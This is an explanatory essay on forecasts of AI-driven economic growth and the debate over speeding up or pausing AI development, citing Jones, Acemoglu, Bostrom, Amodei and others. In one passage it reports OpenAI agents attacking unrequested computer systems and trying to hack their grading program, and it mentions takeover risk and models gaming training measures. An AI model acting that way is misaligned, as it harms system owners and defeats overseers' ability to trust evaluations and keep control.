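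Jones compares the same problem to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that people need in fixed proportions. Eighty of them, such as arithmetic and copying, are already fairly cheap and take only 20% of spending. AI makes these 80 free, and the people who did them move to the other 20 tasks. Those tasks used to get 80% of the economy's resources and now get all of them, so output rises by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8). Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3% a year. Afterwards, growth depends on how fast productivity improves in the remaining 20 tasks.

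If the 80 tasks had instead taken 80% of spending, output would have risen fivefold. The gain is also larger if people can use more of the free things in place of the expensive ones. Because the gain depends on the cost of the work that AI takes over, a count of automated tasks can overstate or understate it.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how much AI remote workers could raise output. Jobs that can be done entirely from home account for about 46% of American wages, and wages are about 60% of national income, so this work accounts for roughly 28% of spending. If AI did all of it for free, and everyone it displaced found equally productive work elsewhere, output would rise by about 38%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add a little over three percentage points to annual growth. Spread over three years, it would add about 11, enough for double-digit growth during that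 period. Weak links limit the total gain, but whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly AI is adopted.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) used past automation to estimate how strong these limits are. They found that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They then built a model in which AI gradually automates production and research. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that output in this model is only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

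That projection depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over new tasks. In the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does.

Jones, who took leave from Stanford University to work for Anthropic from the end of June, has also helped to model faster automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15% a year, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show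 that an economist who takes weak links seriously can still arrive at Amodei's numbers if he assumes that AI spreads fast enough.

A one-time gain can also look like a permanent change while it is happening. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity as people adopted it but stopped adding to growth once nearly everyone had one. A technology that helps people invent other things, as the microscope did, can raise growth for much longer. AI would probably be more like the light bulb if it automated office work and more like the microscope if it automated research.

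### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a few months before he shared that year's Nobel prize. He used a standard result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

*Productivity growth* summarises Acemoglu's assumptions. AI could affect about a fifth of American work tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate roughly a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour is only about half of the cost of a task, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

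Acemoglu's estimate works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on the debate, compares this with the ordinary American rate of 1–1.5%. Klement, in *AI gets the ice bucket challenge*, reports that the total fell to 0.53% when Acemoglu allowed for AI doing less well on harder tasks.

Other economists put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one from the same year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose central estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year was roughly ten times Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) applied an adapted version of Acemoglu's method to individual industries and estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the rich countries most exposed to it.

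Researchers can now check Acemoglu's inputs against surveys. The time savings American workers reported in May 2026 imply that they used AI for about 8% of their work and did that work in about a quarter less time.

| | Acemoglu's estimate for ten years (2024) | Workers' reports (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | About 8% |
| Labour saved on that work | 27% | About 26% |
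| Labour's share of the cost | About 53% | About 53% (assumed) |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% | About 1.2% |

Acemoglu was nearly right about the saving but greatly underestimated how quickly people would use AI. Even if the true gain is half what workers report, AI has already delivered about as much as he expected it to in a decade.

The formula's deeper limitation as a guide to the 2030s is that it only adds up savings on work people already do, and it is accurate only for fairly small changes. It leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years. His method was a sensible way to estimate the effect of the chatbots of 2024, but it can't show what would happen if AI automated research.

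Acemoglu now accepts that AI is potentially "very important and transformative", but he doubts that AI companies are building it well. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects questions that Acemoglu posted in October, along with Gans's replies. Acemoglu suspects that the companies are producing "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, meaning models that pursue the measures they were trained on in ways nobody wanted and become more likely to fail as people demand more of them. By Gans's account, Acemoglu would keep AI within safe domains and treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool.

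If Acemoglu is right, his view also implies slower growth, because an economy can't automate most of its work with systems it has to keep tightly contained. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. He thinks strict limits from the start would have prevented most of today's uses, and that people can learn to manage AI's faults as they manage one another's. His reply is persuasive for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but less so for a failure that does great damage the first time.

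### How optimists answer

Automated research could address the problem of weak links by strengthening all of them at once. Better science might produce cheaper building materials and faster drug trials as well as better software. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model by Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and two other economists in which progress in one field helps the others. In this model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research would have about ten times as much effect as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to hardware research have diminished less steeply.

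The 13% threshold is low, but it applies to every sector, including those where AI does very little today. Crossing it also means only that growth starts to feed on itself, which could be slow at first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI automates research too, but the explosion is still slow because research has weak links of its own. The two models differ mainly in how much the unautomated parts of research slow down the rest.

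Another answer is that robots could remove the physical bottlenecks by building factories that make more robots. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who argues that AGI will set off an "industrial explosion". Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview online, thinks Binder has shown that such an explosion is possible but has shown very little about how likely it is.

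The main constraint on growth is how quickly machines can produce output equal to their own value. Today's capital produces output worth about a third of its value each year. Even if people invested all of that output, the capital stock would grow by only about 28% a year after wear and tear. For the economy to double every year, machines would have to be several times as productive for their cost as they are today.

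A single industry can double its output every year for several years. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year for four years. They did it by taking workers, metal and factory space from other uses, which a whole economy can't do. Robots would supply the workers, but mines, power stations and chip factories would still have to expand at a similar pace.

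Optimists can also argue that GDP misses much of the benefit. If a free AI model replaces a doctor's appointment that cost $200, GDP falls by $200 until the patient spends the money on something else, even if the advice is better. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives another example, in which a new product takes one sixty-seventh of all spending and its output then doubles every year. Each doubling makes a further unit half as valuable to buyers, so the product's share of spending stays the same and measured growth stays at only about 1.5% a year.

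This is a good reason not to judge AI's importance by GDP alone, and Moll and Imas accept that the statistics may miss some of the gains. But the forecasts of 10%, 30% or 100% growth are forecasts of GDP, so this argument doesn't support them. It does support the claim that AI could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did without causing explosive GDP growth. In the first decades of the industrial revolution, world output was still growing by only about 0.5% a year.

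## Whether an early arrival is a reason to speed up

Andreessen and Kokotajlo both think that extremely capable AI is here or close, but Andreessen wants companies to build it faster and Kokotajlo wants them to stop for a while. They can draw opposite conclusions because an early arrival brings forward both the cures AI might find and the disasters it might cause. Most Americans lean toward Kokotajlo's side. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. People can think AI is developing too fast without having any view about superintelligence, for instance because they fear for their jobs.

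### Disease and poverty

The main argument for hurrying is that people are dying of things AI might cure. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen called deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and hoped that poor countries' economies might grow by 20% a year. At that rate, incomes would rise sixfold in a decade, and a one-year delay would leave them about a sixth lower at every later date.

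Amodei has a personal reason to care about delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he has since explained that he wrote the essay about a civilisation that has already dealt with AI's risks. The essay describes what people would gain if all went well, so it is compatible with his wish to slow down.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, concludes that people should speed up AI development. He bases his case on the interests of people alive today, because he thinks nobody can predict how a policy will affect the distant future. He also rejects speeding up medical AI while holding back general-purpose AI. New treatments depend on whole industries (MRI scanners, for example, need large supplies of liquid helium), so he expects general AI workers to do more for health than specialised medical programs. He thinks the same abilities make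 such workers both useful and dangerous.

### What one year of delay costs

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make AI risk a serious subject, has tried to weigh these deaths against the danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if:

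(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, though, so the cost of a limited delay matters more. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the 8.3 billion now alive. Suppose that AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the risk of one is now 10%. If AI arrives today, 90% of people survive on average. If it arrives in a year, 99.25% of them live to see it, and the risk by then is p. The two choices save equally many people when:

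0.9925 × (1 − p) = 0.90

That gives p = 9.3%. Judged only by the lives of people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

| Risk if AI arrives now | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay | Fall in risk that justifies a ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.75 points | None is large enough |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 7.3 points |
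| 50% | 0.4 points | 4.1 points |

Someone who thinks the danger is greater needs a smaller improvement in safety to justify waiting, because many of the people an early AI would cure would die in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a delay of more than about 13 years causes more deaths than it prevents, even if waiting removes the risk completely.

The assumption that AI would end all deaths at once favours speed. If AI could prevent only half of them, the falls in the one-year column would also halve. If cures always reach patients 15 years after the AI that finds them, delaying the AI by a year still delays every cure by a year, so slow hospitals don't necessarily make delay less harmful. Delay is less harmful only if hospitals and regulators use the extra time to prepare.

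Bostrom points out that the answer also depends on a person's age. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so on the same assumptions she should accept a year's delay only if it lowers a 10% risk by almost five percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

Barnett accepts this kind of reasoning. He would gladly delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would not delay it by a decade to cut the risk by one point. The table supports both choices. He favours speed because he thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it.

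In Bostrom's fuller models, some delay is usually best, often of months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow down after about a year. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent". A critic quoted in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, expected people to use the surgery comparison as a general excuse for speed. Bostrom replied that he had examined only the interests of people now alive and would not endorse that as the correct view overall. If future generations count too, even a tiny fall in the risk of extinction can justify a long delay, as he argued in 2003.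 Barnett answers that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the future would not be empty, but this will persuade only people who would value such a civilisation.

### China

Another argument for speed is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. In January, Amodei made this argument against any substantial slowdown, writing that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if companies in democracies stopped. A commenter in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of that essay, objected that how hard it is to get countries to cooperate may be as difficult to predict as how hard it is to control AI. By September, Amodei wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he still warned that compliance would be hard to verify.

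Christiano thinks competition with China is a reason to slow down and secure the laboratories first. If an American company builds superintelligence before it can protect its models, China could steal them, and the company would find it much harder to stop if its AI began to misbehave. This is a strong argument against racing ahead with poor security, because a lead is of little use if a rival can steal the models behind it. It doesn't show that a country with good security should stop while its rival continues.

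Even people who want a global pause disagree about whether one company should stop alone. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that if a race is unavoidable, careful companies should stay ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last possible moment, when they have the most advanced models to study. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies that a company could pause conditionally, moving its researchers to safety and product work and resuming training if others didn't stop in response. A conditional pause would sacrifice less than quitting for good, but the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped too.

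### Central control

Accelerationists also distrust whoever would enforce a slowdown. Andreessen's manifesto cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty and points out that society can impose caution only by restricting what people may do. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce it and become more authoritarian. If they exempted national security, AI work could move into the military, where the public has less oversight.

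These are real dangers, but a race can also concentrate power. If one company automates its research well before the others, a few people could control systems far stronger than anyone else's. Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted in *AI 2027* that racing would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their later plan, described below, would make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. It would also require governments to search for secret AI projects, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts governments more than companies.

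### Learning from gradual release

Barnett argues that technologies become safe mainly through use. Engineers made aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics safer by finding out what went wrong when many people relied on them, and he thinks AI companies have improved their models in the same way. Bostrom adds that a pause could make later progress more abrupt. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could jump ahead when the pause ended, and people would have had no practice with the stages in between.

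This is a good argument for releasing AI in small steps, but a poor one for taking the steps faster. If AI's abilities advance twice as fast, people have half as long to find the faults at each level. People also learn only from models they can use, and a company that automates its research might build several generations of models before it releases one. Learning from use sometimes means stopping, too. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months while engineers corrected it. That works because a crash leaves nearly everyone else alive to learn from it, but it wouldn't work for an AI that people could no longer switch off.

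### Three calls to slow down

Amodei called for AI development to slow down on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government.

Besides AI's faster progress, Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a stronger swarm could take over the whole internet.

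He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He would stop altogether only if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

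The steps Anthropic has taken to slow itself down would provide only a small part of that time. Lifland estimates that the company's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to its next training run would add only two or three days, because other research would continue. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

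Christiano, who wants to pause work on better algorithms, told Patel in November that the risk of AI taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts Christiano's estimate of the chance of disaster at 50% if AI development proceeds at full speed. Christiano also doubts that companies would notice in time that an intelligence explosion was going wrong.

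How long his pause would last depends on the condition for ending it. Patel and Häggström describe a pause that lasts until the companies have much better security, which money and engineering could probably provide. By Mowshowitz's account, the companies should also wait until they are ready to keep their AI under control. That could take far longer, since Christiano gives no current method better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

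His argument also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's advice. A company that hurries to AGI and then pauses has to stop when its model is most valuable and most worth stealing. Christiano's pause would come earlier, when the company would still lose fairly little by stopping, but researchers would then have only weaker models to study.

The AI Futures Project proposes the longest delay. In July it published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which America and China postpone superintelligence until 2040. Both countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that either could destroy the other's AI data centres if the other broke the agreement. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay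 it until the world is ready.

Life would still change very quickly under this plan. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that output would double. Only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. People would get many of AI's benefits before 2040 despite the delay, so it should cause fewer deaths than the ten-year column in the table implies.

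In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier, which leaves less time to negotiate and helps explain why it now wants an immediate pause. Lifland says making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the plan probably needs China's agreement.

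Some opponents of a pause fear it would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment, and that frightened investors might not return. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that a permanent halt is very unlikely, because people won't forget such a valuable technology. Investors could well stay away for some years, but a permanent halt would require every country and company to keep turning down the gains from AI.

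### When a late date helps accelerationists

People who expect advanced AI much later can also oppose restrictions, because they consider them premature. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He later founded an investment firm, AI Fund, and opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because leading models were performing about equally well. He also wanted to stop American states from passing their own AI laws.

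Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 can reasonably oppose a pause in 2026 and still want governments to start work on inspections and a treaty. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. But governments need years to write rules and train inspectors. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force only in August 2024, with many of its duties due later. A late arrival also weakens the argument about China, because it leaves more time to negotiate.

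### Disagreements about dates, risk and values

If everyone learned for certain that a company would fully automate AI research in June 2027, Erdil might no longer think it is too early to pause, and officials who had thought rules premature might change their minds too. But Erdil and Kokotajlo might still not fully agree, because they also disagree about how kindly future AI would treat people.

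News that transformative AI will arrive sooner should hardly change Barnett's view, because he thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction whenever it arrives. Amodei and Lifland already expect transformative AI soon. They disagree about how many years of safety research are needed and whether America and its allies can gain enough time on their own. Evidence that researchers could reliably control stronger models would do more to settle these disputes than a better forecast.

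Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the date and the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one. Two people could accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still disagree about whether to wait, if one is 80 with no children and the other is a parent who cares most about her grandchildren's grandchildren.
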